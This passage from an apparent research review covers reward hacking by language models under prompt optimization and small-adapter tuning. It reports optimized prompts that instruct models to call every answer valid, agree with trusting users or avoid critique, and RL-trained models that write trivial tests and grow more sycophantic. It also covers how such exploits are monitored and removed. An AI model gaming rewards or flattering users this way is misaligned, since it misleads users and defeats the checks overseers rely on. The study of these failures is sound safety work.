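Biddulph and Carroll also shortened the prompts, which gives a rough test of a tighter cap. A language model proposed passages to remove, and the researchers kept the versions with the best combinations of length and reward. The Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663 while its reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65, and it still included the instruction to call every link valid. The grading-code prompt kept a reward of 0.87 with 30 words. Madras and colleagues measured four bits per word for a prompt of that length. At that rate, the 30-word prompt would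 take about 120 bits to encode, less than the 208 bits in 13 trained numbers.

In all three settings, prompts could be cut by more than half and still state the exploit as often as before, while keeping at least 95% of the reward. Combining a length limit with pressure to score well first removes the instructions that contribute least to the reward, and the exploit stayed because it contributed a lot.

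Prompt optimizers can also game criteria that nobody designed to be exploitable. *PrefPO* compares its own optimizer with TextGrad, which revises prompts using a language model's written criticism. Both had to improve 148 prompts that asked for responses meeting explicit rules. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's for gaming the criteria. The two optimizers had similar success rates, at 84.5% and 82.4%.

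TextGrad's prompts also grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO's. The optimizer with more gaming thus produced longer prompts, which gives some support to a length limit, but the optimizers differ in other ways that could explain the difference in gaming.

### Reading and editing the exploit

An optimized prompt that causes hacking usually contains an explicit description of the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 check for such descriptions in GEPA's prompts and in the written reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The judge models agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels.

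On Hinted MMLU, 95% of GEPA's prompts stated the exploit. On Word Chain, among models that hacked often, the prompt stated it 93% of the time when the optimizer was looking for exploits and 32% of the time in the single run without help. The reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning stated it 1% of the time. On Targeted Sycophancy, that reasoning stated the exploit about 45% of the time for the models that hacked most. Claude Opus 5 counted statements as hacking more readily and would have raised this to about 75%, still below the figure for prompts.

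The comparison favours prompts because the exploits are simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning about them. Complex exploits, such as those in programming tasks, often require a model to plan in its written reasoning, and Biddulph and Carroll do not expect prompts to be easier to monitor than that reasoning.

A developer who finds an exploit in a prompt can delete it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro do this, as a stand-in for a human editor, after telling it which exploit to remove. In all three settings, hacking fell and the true reward rose. They then repeated the edit with only a general definition of reward hacking, since a developer may not know the exploit in advance. This worked about as well on two of the tasks, but not on Word Chain:

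| Word Chain prompts | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| From GEPA, unedited | 47.0% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 24.7% | 0.49 |
| Edited with a general definition | 43.4% | 0.41 |

With the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. Recognizing an exploit can therefore require information about the task as well as the prompt itself.

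Edited prompts sometimes kept wording that encouraged hacking. One prompt no longer told the model to agree with trusting users, but it told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support those users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader would probably notice such oddities.

An exploit that the base model already uses is harder to catch, because it can occur without an instruction in the prompt. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized its own answers regardless of the prompt, so the optimized prompts contained no instruction to avoid criticism. A developer reading the prompt would see only the instructions that tuning added, and would also have to test the base model for exploits.

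A small update can also be unreadable. Nobody can read 13 trained numbers or a soft prompt, and some search methods produce effective prompts that look like nonsense. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them in ordinary English. Limiting an update's size in bits would not guarantee readability, but requiring all tuning to be in plain language would at least exclude the obviously unreadable cases.

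Changes to weights can be removable too, if developers plan for it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training a separate adapter to absorb the unwanted behaviour, then deleting it. Before the deletion, models wrote trivial tests, one type of hack, in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, hacking of all types fell to nearly zero, and the models still solved about 16 percentage points more tasks than the base model. Developers can delete such an adapter without being able to interpret it, but they need some way to direct the unwanted behaviour into it during training.

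### Staying close to the base model

Another argument for small updates is that they preserve more of the base model's behaviour. Limiting how much a model's behaviour changes can reduce hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes adding to GRPO a KL penalty that discourages responses the initial model would rarely give in its default character. On coding tasks, the hacking rate reached 49.8% without the penalty and was close to zero with it, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain. The penalty limits the change in behaviour directly, so it does not need a cap on the number of trained parameters.

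Limiting the adapter's size provides the same protection less reliably. In the insecure-code experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, full fine-tuning moved the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did. Yet the rank-1 model gave far more misaligned answers, because part of its smaller movement was in a harmful direction.

Tuning that stays close to the base model can preserve or worsen the model's existing faults, even without a flawed reward to exploit. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models with 7 to 70 billion weights various faults, then used small adapters to train them to respond more consistently. Most of the seven methods trained the model on its own outputs. Two of the seven reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, and they reduced it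 in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones.
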